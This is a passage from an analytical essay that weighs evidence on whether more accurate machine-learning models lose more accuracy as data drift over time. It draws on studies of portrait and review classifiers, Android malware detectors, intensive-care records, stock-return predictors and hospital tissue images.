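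The perceptron decayed as much as equally accurate local networks. It may have learned the same local cues, which alignment made easy, or broader cues that faded just as quickly. The averages are consistent with both explanations. If it learned the local cues, local features could still be the fragile ones, but a built-in preference for them would not be what makes a network decay.

### The size of the networks

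The networks matched on accuracy differ in size, since the medium perceptron has over four times as many parameters as the small convolutional network. The result fits the argument better when the networks are matched on size. The small convolutional network started 17.6 points above the small perceptron and lost 5.2 points more. Its higher starting accuracy supports the part of premise 1 that says a preference for local structure raises accuracy within the period.

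But these networks differ in capacity even though they have equal parameter counts. Each first-layer unit of a perceptron needs 3,072 weights, while a three-by-three filter on a colour image needs 27. The small perceptron's 98,000 parameters therefore allow at most about 32 first-layer units, so it must reduce each portrait to 32 numbers. This bottleneck may explain much of its low accuracy, and therefore much of its low decay.

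Comparisons within a family support this reading, because the size changes while the bias stays the same. The medium perceptron started 16.3 points more accurate than the small one and lost 5.6 points more. The large vision transformer has four times as many parameters as the medium one, but it started 7.9 points lower and lost 2.1 points less. Size seems to affect decay mainly when it makes a network more accurate.

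Rearranging the pixels of every portrait in the same random order could separate the effect of size from that of locality. A perceptron would learn as well as before because it does not use the pixels' arrangement. A convolutional network would keep its size but lose the benefit of its bias towards local detail. If its decay then fell only as much as its lower accuracy predicts, locality would have no separate effect.

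### Product reviews

On the Amazon reviews, the recurrent networks decayed fastest, even though the convolutional networks are the family with a preference for local detail. The table compares the smallest network of each family, which are similar in size (83,000 to 99,000 trainable parameters).

| Model | How it uses word order | Starting error | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFN-S (feed-forward) | ignores it | 0.766 | 0.075 |
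| TextCNN-S (convolutional) | within short phrases | 0.746 | 0.114 |
| TX-S (transformer) | across the review | 0.686 | 0.090 |
| BiGRU-S (recurrent) | across the review, in sequence | 0.680 | 0.116 |

The first two rows support the idea that local features are fragile, because the convolutional network started only slightly ahead of the feed-forward one and its error rose about 50% more. The larger convolutional networks do not repeat this pattern. The medium one's error rose by 0.093, compared with 0.077 for the medium feed-forward network, and the large one's rose by 0.078, compared with 0.089. Both also started with higher errors than their feed-forward counterparts, so a preference for short phrases gave them no initial advantage.

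The last two rows are the better evidence that architecture affects decay. The transformer and the recurrent network were almost equal in size and starting error, yet the recurrent network's error rose by 0.026 more. A preference for local detail cannot explain this difference, since both networks can connect distant words. The difference might arise because the recurrent network reads words in sequence, but the study does not identify what it learned that the transformer did not.

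The text networks are also a weak test of locality because their input comes from RoBERTa, which has already mixed information from the rest of the review into the numbers for each word. A filter that covers three words therefore indirectly receives information from many more.

### Texture, shortcuts and feature erosion

The best-known evidence that convolutional networks favour local detail is a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. It used 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, named the texture more often than the shape, while people did the reverse. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises the experiment.

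Later work weakened this result. Kim and colleagues point out that the score measures only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the textures were also hard for people to identify. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised the shape score even though the shapes had not changed.

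Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. To disrupt local shape, they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. A standard residual network kept only 28% of its accuracy after the shuffling, while people kept 76%. The network kept 80% when texture was smoothed away instead. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing. They compared blurred and distorted images in which the categories were about equally hard to separate, and found that all five convolutional networks they tested depended more on texture.

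Researchers still dispute whether these networks rely more on shape or texture, but local shape and texture are both local details, so the networks seem to depend on local detail either way. It is less clear whether convolution causes this. Burgert and colleagues also tested a pretrained version of the same residual architecture, whose developers had used modern training methods, including improved ways of varying the training images. It kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape, and a vision transformer kept 64%. Some other convolutional networks with modern training kept less than 25%, so architecture may still play a part. The subject of the images mattered too, with networks for medical images depending more on colour and networks for satellite images more on texture.

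Geirhos and colleagues also wrote an often-cited 2020 paper on shortcut learning, in which a model uses an easy cue instead of learning the intended task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that ordinary tests often miss shortcuts because the held-out data contain them too, as with ties in the yearbooks.

An easy cue can also displace features that a network has already learned. Masarczyk, Trzciński and Ostaszewski (2023, *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features*) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until they made no errors on the training images. They then continued training on the same photographs with a square added in the corner, whose colour indicated the class. Accuracy on the original images, without squares, fell to the level of random guessing, even though the altered photographs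 still contained everything the networks had used before.

Masarczyk and colleagues call this feature erosion. The networks' internal representations also became much simpler, and those at the second layer were already sufficient to classify the marked images about as well as the whole network did. When trained again on the original photographs, the networks learned more slowly than new ones and did not catch up within the same amount of training. Adding squares to only a modest share of the images caused some forgetting.

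Erosion is worse than the loss in the two-feature model. There, a classifier that relied too heavily on a sharp feature still kept a stable one, and its accuracy fell only to 67.3% when the sharp feature vanished. But the experiment used a square that identified the class perfectly, which is a far better cue than a tie, and then removed it completely. It also tested only convolutional and residual networks. A perceptron could learn a coloured square in a fixed corner just as easily, so the result is evidence that networks favour easy cues, but not that convolution causes this.

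## Whether the most discriminative features change the most

The portrait and review networks learned their own features, so researchers cannot simply look up which ones became less predictive. Android malware detection allows a more direct test of premise 2, because many detectors use a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission or whether its code contains a certain web address. Researchers can therefore count how many malicious and legitimate apps have each feature in each month.

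### Weight multiplied by trend

In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) examined Drebin, a popular linear detector. Drebin gives each of 465,608 features a weight. An app's score is the sum of the weights of its features plus a constant, and Drebin flags the app as malicious if the score is at least zero. They trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. The average score of the malicious apps fell towards zero and turned negative after ten months, while that of the legitimate apps hardly changed, so the detector got worse mainly by missing malware rather than by raising more false alarms.

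To find the features responsible, Angioni and colleagues split the fall in the malware score into one part per feature. Let w_j be the weight of feature j, b the constant, p_j(t) the share of malicious apps that have the feature in month t, and m_j the slope of a straight line fitted to those shares. Then:

- average malware score in month t = b + Σ w_j·p_j(t)
- change in that score per month ≈ Σ w_j·m_j

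The product w_j·m_j is the feature's T-stability. For example, one feature had a weight of 0.70, and the share of malicious apps with that feature fell by about 3.2 percentage points a month. Its T-stability was 0.70 × (−0.032), or about −0.022, so it lowered the average malware score by about 0.022 each month. A large negative value means that either a sign of malware is becoming rarer in malware or a sign of legitimate software is becoming more common in it.

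About 100 of the 465,608 features had large negative values, and Angioni and colleagues conclude that these features cause most of the decay. But they estimated the trends from the 2014 training data, so the values show how the score would fall if those trends continued, not how much each feature contributed to the losses in 2015 and 2016.

T-stability also cannot show that heavily weighted features drift more, because the weight is part of the score. A feature can reach the top 100 through a large weight, a steep trend or both. The concentration in so few features could also arise without any link between weight and trend, because many of the features are web addresses or names of app components, most of which presumably occur in too few apps to have a steep trend. If only one malicious app in a thousand has a feature, that share cannot fall by three percentage points a month, whatever the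 feature's weight.

The paper lists weights and trends for 20 of the unstable features. The feature with the largest weight (1.14) has the third-flattest trend, and the one with the smallest (0.15) has the fourth-steepest. A feature with a small weight can enter such a list only if its trend is steep, so this pattern is not evidence against premise 2. A proper test would compare weights with trends across all features common enough to have a measurable trend.

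It would also have to include legitimate apps, which T-stability leaves out. If a sign of malware becomes rarer in both malicious and legitimate apps, its T-stability is negative, but the sign may separate the two classes as well as before.

### Limiting the weights of unstable features

Angioni and colleagues then trained a detector that relies less on the 100 most unstable features. Their method, SVM-CB, minimises the usual training error but caps the size of those features' weights. They tried a loose cap of 0.8 and a tight cap of 0.2, and measured recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector catches.

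| Detector | First month | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Drebin | 76.4% | 28.8% in month 16, 45.3% in month 21 |
| Loose cap | 69.4% | 43.2% in month 22 |
| Tight cap | below 70% | mostly 50% to 60%, 35.8% in month 22 |

The ordinary detector was best at first and declined fastest, as one would expect from Holzinger and Colletti's argument. The ranking also reversed, though recall alone could not establish this, because a detector can catch more malware simply by flagging more apps. Angioni and colleagues therefore also compared the area under the ROC curve, counting only false-alarm rates up to 5%. On this measure, the ordinary detector fell behind both capped versions at around month 10.

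The caps may not have caused the whole difference. Only two of the 20 listed weights exceed 0.8 in the ordinary detector, so the loose cap may have constrained few weights, yet recall in the first month was seven points lower. The capped versions also used a different training objective, which may account for some of the gap.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, repeated the comparison with a larger collection of apps, again training on 2014. The capped detector's monthly F1 scores averaged 0.824 in 2015, against 0.858 for ordinary Drebin. It stayed behind through 2018 but was ahead in every year from 2019, with 0.645 against 0.601 in 2024. This confirms the trade-off between accuracy now and accuracy later, but the reversal took about four years instead of the ten months in the earlier comparison. A company that retrained its detector every year would have lost accuracy by capping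 the weights.

### Discriminative features that lasted

Zheng and colleagues also tracked discriminative features chosen without using a model's weights. Their definitions are based on a feature's active ratio, the share of apps in a group that have the feature.

- A feature is **stable** if its active ratio among all apps in each later period stays within a margin ε of its ratio in the training data.
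- It is **discriminative** if its active ratios among malicious and legitimate apps differ by at least δ.
- It is **temporally invariant** if it is stable and remains discriminative in every period.

A feature can be stable in this sense even if its relation to the label weakens. Suppose 10% of apps are malicious, and 60% of malicious apps and 10% of legitimate ones have a feature. Its active ratio among all apps is 15%. If the share of malicious apps with the feature then falls to 20%, the active ratio falls only to 11%. The feature would count as stable with a margin of five points, although the difference between the classes has shrunk from 50 points to 10. The third definition excludes it if δ is above 10 points.

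Zheng and colleagues tested this on 110,723 legitimate and 20,790 malicious apps from 2014 to 2021. They picked the ten features with the largest difference between the classes in the 2014 training data and tracked that difference through 30 later intervals. They also trained DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, and estimated how much its predictions depended on each feature.

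The ten most discriminative features stayed discriminative even as DeepDrebin's performance declined. The ten features that mattered most to DeepDrebin fluctuated much more. Many of the lasting features involve powerful operations that legitimate apps rarely need, so they reflect malicious behavior more than incidental patterns in the data.

This is the most direct evidence against premise 2, and the way Zheng and colleagues chose the features makes it stronger. Picking the ten largest differences in one year should favour features at a temporary peak, the selection effect described earlier, yet these ten did not fade much. Still, ten features are few, and Zheng and colleagues plot them over time without estimating whether discriminative features in general change more or less than others. Also, the network's ten most important features come from the test period, so the two sets differ in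 period as well as in how they were chosen.

The two malware studies seem to disagree about two features, each of which records whether an app asks to be notified of a particular event on the phone. Their T-stability values are among the most negative, and the share of malicious apps with each feature fell by roughly three percentage points a month in 2014. Zheng and colleagues treat both features as durable signs of adware, because adware relies on these notifications to time its advertisements.

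Both findings can be right if the mix of malware families changed, because a feature can then become more or less common across all malware while staying stable within each family. Suppose 80% of the apps in one family have a feature and no apps in other families do. If that family shrinks from half of all malware to a quarter, the feature's share falls from 40% to 20%, even though no family's behaviour has changed. The mix changed substantially in Zheng and colleagues' data, where some leading families of 2014 later almost disappeared.

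### Training for features that last

TIF (temporal invariant training framework) aims to make a network rely on features that are both discriminative and stable, and trains it in two stages. It adapts invariant risk minimisation by treating each month of the training data as a separate environment.

1. The network learns to classify apps within each month. An extra term in the training objective gives each class several reference points, so that different malware families can gather around different points. It also keeps the centres of the two classes apart.
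2. The network continues from there with all months together, and the objective gains a penalty for features whose usefulness varies between months.

To compute the penalty, the method multiplies the network's output by a scale factor of 1 and measures how fast each month's error would change if the factor changed. It then squares these rates and averages them over the months. If the network gave a moderate weight to a feature that was strong evidence of malware in January but weak evidence in December, the penalty would be positive, because a larger factor would reduce the January error and a smaller factor would reduce the December error.

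The tables do not give F1 on the held-out apps from 2014 alone, so TIF may have slightly reduced in-distribution accuracy. The closest figure is an average that covers those apps and the first test segment. TIF raised this average from 0.911 to 0.949 for malware families present in training and from 0.903 to 0.918 for new ones. TIF also helped all three kinds of detector in the first year after the cutoff.

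| Detector | 2015, ordinary | 2015, TIF | 2024, ordinary | 2024, TIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin (Drebin's features) | 0.859 | 0.928 | 0.625 | 0.654 |
| Malscan (links between function calls) | 0.842 | 0.902 | 0.605 | 0.641 |
| BERTroid (permissions) | 0.771 | 0.833 | 0.551 | 0.593 |

In this table, TIF mostly raises scores across the whole period, although Zheng and colleagues say that it slows ageing. DeepDrebin's score fell by 0.234 between 2015 and 2024 with ordinary training and by 0.274 with TIF, and the other two detectors also lost slightly more with TIF. As on the portraits, the version that started ahead lost more but stayed ahead.

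Zheng and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, which helps isolate the effect of the stability penalty. Adding only the first-stage term to DeepDrebin raised the 2015 score from 0.859 to 0.902. Adding the penalty as well left the 2015 score almost unchanged, at 0.900, but raised the 2021 score from 0.704 to 0.731. However, when the reference-point term was active in both stages, the penalty raised the 2015 score from 0.913 to 0.928 and left the 2021 score about the same (0.720 without it, 0.717 with it). Much of TIF's advantage therefore comes from separating the classes better, not from avoiding unstable features.

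Another measure in the study supports this reading. For each feature, Zheng and colleagues multiplied the current difference between the classes by the network's reliance on the feature, then summed the products. For malware families present in training, the total fell over the ten test segments from 27.2 to 12.0 (44% of its initial value) for DeepDrebin with ordinary training, and from 32.2 to 12.5 (39%) with TIF. TIF made the network rely more on discriminative features, but did not preserve a larger share of that reliance over time.

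### Stability across a whole set of features

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, measured stability across all features at once. For each feature, they used a statistical test to check whether its values were significantly higher in malicious apps, significantly higher in legitimate ones, or neither. They did this once for the training data and once for the next batch of apps. A feature then contributes to the stability score as follows:

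- +1 if it points to the same class in both
- −1 if it points to opposite classes, or is significant in only one of the two
- 0 if it is significant in neither

The stability score is the average over all features. It correlated with the detectors' F1 scores at 0.58 for Android apps and 0.72 for Windows programs, so stability accounts for about a third of the variation in F1 in the Android data and about half in the Windows data. Minnei and colleagues caution that detectors with similar stability scores can have different F1 scores.

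The correlations combine detectors that were never updated with detectors updated in several ways, so some of the relation may arise only because fresh training data improve both numbers. The score also depends on how many apps a batch contains. A weak but lasting feature may be significant in a large training set but not in a small later batch, and would then count as unstable.

The study's main limitation for premise 2 is that it counts every significant feature equally, however well the feature separates the classes. It shows that detectors do worse when more features lose their relation to the label, but not whether the strongest features are the most likely to lose it.

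The same experiments do contain some evidence for Holzinger and Colletti's wider argument. Minnei and colleagues compared a linear detector with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same Android apps. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 1% of legitimate apps.

| Detector | F1 if retrained every quarter | F1 if never retrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 85.4 | 80.0 | 5.4 |
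| Random forest | 86.1 | 78.1 | 8.0 |

The random forest was better when kept up to date, though by only 0.7 points, and worse when not. Harder test periods cannot explain this reversal, because the old and updated detectors were tested on the same apps. But the updated detectors also had more training data, and the random forest may have benefited more from that.

### Intensive-care records

A feature's stability can depend heavily on how people record it. In 2008, a Boston hospital replaced the record system in its intensive-care units, and the new system gave every measurement a new code. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. A model that had learned to use code 211 no longer received any heart rates, although the relation between heart rate and survival was presumably the same as before.

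*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 21,877 stays to predict which patients would die in intensive care, based on the first 24 hours of data. One set of models received 181 raw measurements, each with its own code. Another received the same measurements in 68 groups defined by clinical experts, such as one for heart rate and one for blood glucose. The researchers retrained each model every year on data from all earlier years.

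The table gives the AUC on random splits, which mix all years, and the largest drop in AUC from 2003, the first test year, to any later year. LSTM and GRU-D are recurrent networks.

| Model | Raw, random split | Grouped, random split | Raw, largest fall | Grouped, largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
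| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping made every model more accurate on random splits and reduced every fall in performance, so there was no trade-off between accuracy and stability. The pattern was similar for predicting which patients would stay longer than three days. Grouping raised the random forest's AUC on random splits from 0.70 to 0.71 and reduced its largest fall in AUC from 0.10 to 0.03.

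This comparison favours grouping in two ways. First, the random splits mix records from both systems, so each measurement appears under an old raw code and a new one, and each code is missing for many patients. Grouping might show a smaller advantage within the years before 2008. Second, the experts drew up the groups knowing both systems. A hospital could do the same when it changes systems, but nobody could have listed the new codes in 2003.

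Methods that did not use expert knowledge helped less. Nestor and colleagues used principal component analysis to compress the raw measurements into 68 numbers. With logistic regression, this raised the AUC on random splits from 0.71 to 0.79, but over successive years the compressed data did consistently worse than the raw measurements. A developer who relied on random splits would have chosen the less durable option. Matching the codes automatically by their written descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but did not help the random forest or the LSTM recover after 2008.

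Among the models with raw measurements, the random forest had the highest AUC on random splits, and its AUC fell the most. But it still had the highest average over the later years, at 0.76, just ahead of GRU-D at 0.75. Complex models did less well in an earlier study of wound healing that Nestor and colleagues mention. They were clearly better than simple ones on data from mixed periods, but had no advantage on later patients.

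### Stock-return predictors

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) individually tracked a larger set of predictors, 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or its recent price rise, that earlier studies had linked to later stock returns. For most of them, they formed a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks for which the characteristic predicts the highest returns and sells short the fifth for which it predicts the lowest. The portfolio's monthly return measures the predictor's strength, much as the difference in active ratios does for an app's features.

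The average return was 0.58% a month in the period the original studies covered. It was 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of chance and selective searching in the original studies. They attribute the rest of the decline mainly to investors who read the research and traded on it until prices adjusted.

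Predictors with higher original returns declined more. The study fitted a straight line relating the change in each period to the original return. The next table uses the line's coefficients to estimate the change for an average predictor and for predictors one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Original monthly return | Before publication | After publication | Share kept after publication |
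|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 0.24% | 0.08% | 44% |
| 0.58% | 0.43% | 0.26% | 45% |
| 0.98% | 0.61% | 0.44% | 45% |

After publication, the strongest predictor's return falls by 0.54 percentage points and the weakest's by about 0.10, but each keeps about 45% of its original return. Premise 2 therefore holds when decay is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a share of the original return. The predictors also stay in the same order, so an investor who could not update the list would still do best, on average, with those that were strongest before publication.

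Before publication, strong predictors lose a larger share of their return. The estimates imply that the strongest of the three keeps 63% of its return and the average one keeps 74%, while the weakest gains. We would expect this pattern if the highest past returns owed most to luck. The pattern is uncertain, however, because the shares differ only if the line's intercept is not zero, and the estimated intercept is not significantly different from zero.

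McLean and Pontiff offer two explanations for the larger losses of strong predictors. These predictors' original returns may contain more statistical bias, or the predictors may attract more traders. Several results suggest that trading is at least part of the cause. Trading volume in the stocks concerned rose after publication, as did short selling of the disfavoured stocks relative to the favoured ones. Returns after publication were also higher for portfolios of stocks that are costly or risky to trade. Published predictors resemble the words in a spam filter, because using them gives people a reason to change the behaviour behind them. The people in the yearbook portraits had no such reason to change their hairstyles, so the result may not carry over to the yearbooks.

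### Why a model may not rely on the most discriminative features

A network trained to separate two classes can rely on features other than those that separate them best, partly because the difference in active ratios does not determine a feature's best weight. The example below uses two invented features, with the weights that are best for a linear detector if the features occur independently within each class.

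| Feature | Malicious apps with it | Legitimate apps with it | Difference | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.8 |
| Rare | 5% | 0.1% | 4.9 points | 4.0 |

The common feature is about eight times as discriminative by Zheng and colleagues' definition, but the rare one has more than twice the weight because its presence is much stronger evidence that an app is malicious. If 10% of apps are malicious, 85% of the apps with the rare feature are malicious, compared with 25% of those with the common one.

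A rare feature of this kind may come from a single malware family or one piece of shared code, and disappear with it. If it vanished from malware, the average malware score would fall by 4.0 × 0.05, or 0.20. The common feature would have to fall from 60% to about 49% of malicious apps to lower the score as much. So the "most discriminative" features may or may not be fragile depending on whether researchers rank them by the difference in shares or by the strength of the evidence when they are present. Zheng and colleagues tested only the difference in shares.

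Overlap between features is another reason. A permission and the function that requires it usually occur in the same apps. A detector can divide the weight between them, so that each looks less important than a weaker feature that supplies separate information. Removing one would do little harm, but a change that affected both could do a lot. All of these malware studies measure features one at a time, so they miss such groups.

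Holzinger and Colletti's argument works only if the discriminative features are largely the same as the features the models rely on. They attribute the leading models' accuracy to discriminative features in premise 1, but the models' decay to the relied-on features in premise 3. In the Android data from 2014 to 2021, the ten features that best separated the classes lasted, but the detector relied on other features and its performance declined. Ordinary training can thus produce a detector that decays even when strong and durable features are available. A more accurate detector might make better use of those features, so its extra accuracy would not have to come from features that will soon change.

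## Whether accurate image classifiers stay ahead as images age

The 21 portrait networks ranked in almost the same order on later portraits, although the most accurate ones lost the most percentage points of accuracy. Studies with many more models have found similarly stable rankings on other images. Miller and colleagues trained about 3,000 classifiers on small photographs, satellite images, wildlife pictures and tissue samples, then tested each one on held-out data of the same kind and on data that differed in some way. On most of the datasets, models that were more accurate on the held-out data were also more accurate on the changed data, and the two accuracies were very closely related.

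### Accuracy on a line

Miller and colleagues plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the changed data on the vertical axis. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The probit function turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so differences near 100% take up more space. On these axes, the points lie close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores on the changed data that the line accounts for.

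| Training data | What changes in the test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | new photographs, collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | new photographs, collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife) | other cameras | 66 pretrained | 0.881 |

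Random forests and other older methods that work directly on pixels lie on the same line as convolutional networks. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moves the network along the line but rarely off it. Starting accuracy therefore predicts later accuracy regardless of the model's design, much as it predicted decay for the 12 portrait networks that Holzinger and Colletti trained from scratch (the other nine of the 21 were frozen encoders).

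### Satellite images from later years

Only the satellite dataset in this table tests change over time. Models classify each image as one of 62 types of land or building use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. They are trained on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and the main test uses 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

The result in the table reflects changes in both time and region, because it uses only each model's accuracy in the region where it did worst, usually Africa. A model could do badly there because the images are newer or because it was trained on few African images. Miller and colleagues also computed accuracy over all regions together, which leaves time as the main difference. R² was again above 0.98, both for 2016 to 2018 and for a separate set from 2013 to 2016.

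Models with similar scores can still swap places when R² is 0.984. That value implies that models typically deviate from the line by about 13% of the standard deviation of later scores. If that standard deviation were ten points, a typical deviation would be 1.3 points. A developer could then use the line to choose a model that starts ten points ahead, but a half-point lead would be little guide to which model will score higher later.

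The satellite images also changed less than the portraits did. In the Wild-Time benchmark, Yao and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on satellite images up to 2015, and its accuracy fell from 58.1% to 54.1% on images from 2016 and 2017. The accuracy of their portrait network fell from 98.0% to 79.5% on portraits from after 1970. A four-point drop leaves little room for the most accurate models to lose their lead, so the satellite line is good evidence about mild drift over a few years but weak evidence about more severe drift.

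### How leaders can lose more and stay ahead

Suppose that plotting later accuracy against starting accuracy on ordinary axes gives a straight line with slope b. Two models that start ten points apart will then be 10b points apart later. If b is 0.6, the leader loses four points more than its rival but is still six points ahead. The leader loses more and stays ahead whenever b is between 0 and 1. If b is above 1, the leader loses fewer points and its lead grows. If b is below 0, the order reverses.

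On probit axes, the most accurate models can lose more percentage points of accuracy even when the line's slope is above 1, because the same distance on the probit scale corresponds to more percentage points near 50% than near 0% or 100%. The next table uses an invented line with a slope of 1.1 that crosses the vertical axis at −0.5.

| Starting accuracy | On the probit scale | Later, on the probit scale | Later accuracy | Points lost |
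|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | −1 | −1.6 | 5.5% | 10.4 |
| 50.0% | 0 | −0.5 | 30.9% | 19.1 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1.7 | 95.5% | 2.2 |

The classifiers keep the same accuracy ranking as images age, and this never changes, but the amount of accuracy they lose grows with starting accuracy up to about 52% and then shrinks. Researchers who studied only models between 16% and 50% would conclude that accurate models decay faster, and those who studied only models between 50% and 98% would conclude the opposite, although all the models lie on one line.

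Miller and colleagues also describe how replacing some of a good model's answers with random guesses makes it lose less accuracy over time. If enough answers from CNN-L, the large convolutional portrait network, were replaced to lower its initial accuracy to 69.4%, matching the small perceptron MLP-S, it would score 63.2% on later portraits. It would lose 6.2 points, fewer than MLP-S did, but would be less useful than the original CNN-L in both periods. A small loss is therefore not evidence that a model relies on stable features.

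### Why a line appears, and what would break it

To explain the line, Miller and colleagues use a model close to the Gaussian one described earlier. The two classes again have opposite averages, here the lists μ and −μ with one number for each of d features, but every feature has the same noise, with standard deviation σ. The change in the data has three parts:

- the separation between the classes is multiplied by α
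- the noise is multiplied by γ
- the class averages move apart or together by an amount β along a random direction Δ

A linear classifier with weights θ has these accuracies on the probit scale, where |θ| is the length of the list of weights:

- before the change: θ·μ / (σ|θ|)
- after the change: (α/γ) × (accuracy before) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ/|θ|)

After the change, the first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term scatters the points around that line. This scatter is tiny when the number of features, d, is large, because a random direction has about 1/√d of its length along any particular set of weights. With 100,000 features, as in Miller and colleagues' simulation, that fraction is about 0.3%. They set α to 0.7 and γ to 1, so a classifier that starts at 97.7% falls to about 91.9%, and one that starts at 84.1% falls to about 75.8%.

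The result depends on the direction of the change being unrelated to the classifiers' weights. Premise 2, that drift mainly affects the features the leading models use, conflicts with this condition. If the change pointed exactly against a classifier's weights, the second term would be about 300 times as large, and that classifier would fall far below the line. The close fit on the satellite images therefore counts against premise 2 for those images. It doesn't refute the premise, because the points could still form a line, though a flatter one, if models kept a steadily smaller share of their strength as accuracy rose.

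Miller and colleagues also found that adding the same amount of random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images weakened the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original images and their accuracy on the noisy ones. R² fell to 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images themselves.

The Gaussian model suggests why uniform noise could be especially bad for strong features. Some features are strong because the classes are far apart, and others because they have little noise. Suppose one feature has a separation of 1 and noise of 0.5, for a strength of 2, while another has a separation of 2 and noise of 2, for a strength of 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both lowers each strength to 0.89, which is 45% of the first feature's original strength and 89% of the second's. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only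 the first feature falls from 97.7% to 81.4%, the same as that of one that uses only the second. With slightly more noise, the classifier that uses the second feature would be more accurate.

So premise 2 can hold without any change in fashion or behaviour. A new camera or a coarser scan that adds grain to every image would most weaken the features that were strong because they had little noise. This would not apply to features that are strong because the classes differ greatly.

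Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can together destroy the positive correlation. A likely reason is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the right one.

### Tissue samples from another hospital

The line also fails on Camelyon17, where models must detect tumour tissue in small images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, which stains and photographs its samples differently. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) points out that traces of staining may help a model at the training hospitals and mislead it elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital.

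Teney and colleagues looked for a trade-off within this scatter. They started from ten copies of a convolutional network that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They froze everything except the final layer, which they retrained for one to ten passes through the data, with ten new seeds each time. This gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

They also trained final layers in groups of 24, adding to the usual error a penalty for every pair whose predictions responded to the same features in the same way. The penalty pushed some of the layers to use features that ordinary training would have neglected.

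In nearly every case, the ordinary classifiers with slightly higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The diverse classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracy, which made the pattern clearer. Among the weaker ones, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital rose together. Beyond a certain point, accuracy at the new hospital fell as in-distribution accuracy kept rising.

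This is the rank reversal described in premise 4, found on real images. The classifiers compared with each other all used the same frozen network and differed only in how they weighted its features, so the result does not support an explanation based on architecture. Feature weighting also made a large difference in the Gaussian example. The experiment does not give developers a way to choose the better classifier in advance, because Teney and colleagues used labelled images from the new hospital to identify it.

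### Why earlier studies missed the trade-off

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared too narrow a range of models. Researchers usually train many architectures for a fixed, long time and keep the versions with the best held-out scores. Different architectures often learn similar things, and selecting by held-out score discards any model that trades some accuracy for robustness.

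In their own data, the downward trends disappeared when they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten starting networks together. The points formed a vertical strip, with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy and widely varying accuracy at the new hospital. The differences between starting networks were large enough to hide the smaller trend within each one.

Miller and colleagues' results also suggest that training time matters. On the tissue images, R² was 0.39 for models trained to the end and averaged over ten runs, but 0.77 when they stopped training each model at its best held-out score. Their satellite results are harder to attribute to selection, because they varied training time there too and the models stayed on the line. But they did not force models to use different features, so there may be better compromises that ordinary training doesn't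 produce.

### Which of these changes happen over time

Camelyon17 compares hospitals, so it cannot show that accurate models age faster. Teney and colleagues ran similar experiments on five other datasets, three of which test models on data from later periods. For these they compared training methods, random seeds and numbers of passes through the data.

| Dataset | What changes | Relation between the two accuracies |
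|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | backgrounds switch between two classes of bird | inverse |
| CivilComments (text) | performance is measured on the worst group | small trade-off with a frozen network, larger with a retrained one |
| Yearbook (images) | time | mostly positive, small trade-off at the top |
| Hospital readmission (records) | time | mostly positive |
| arXiv (text) | time | clear trade-off |

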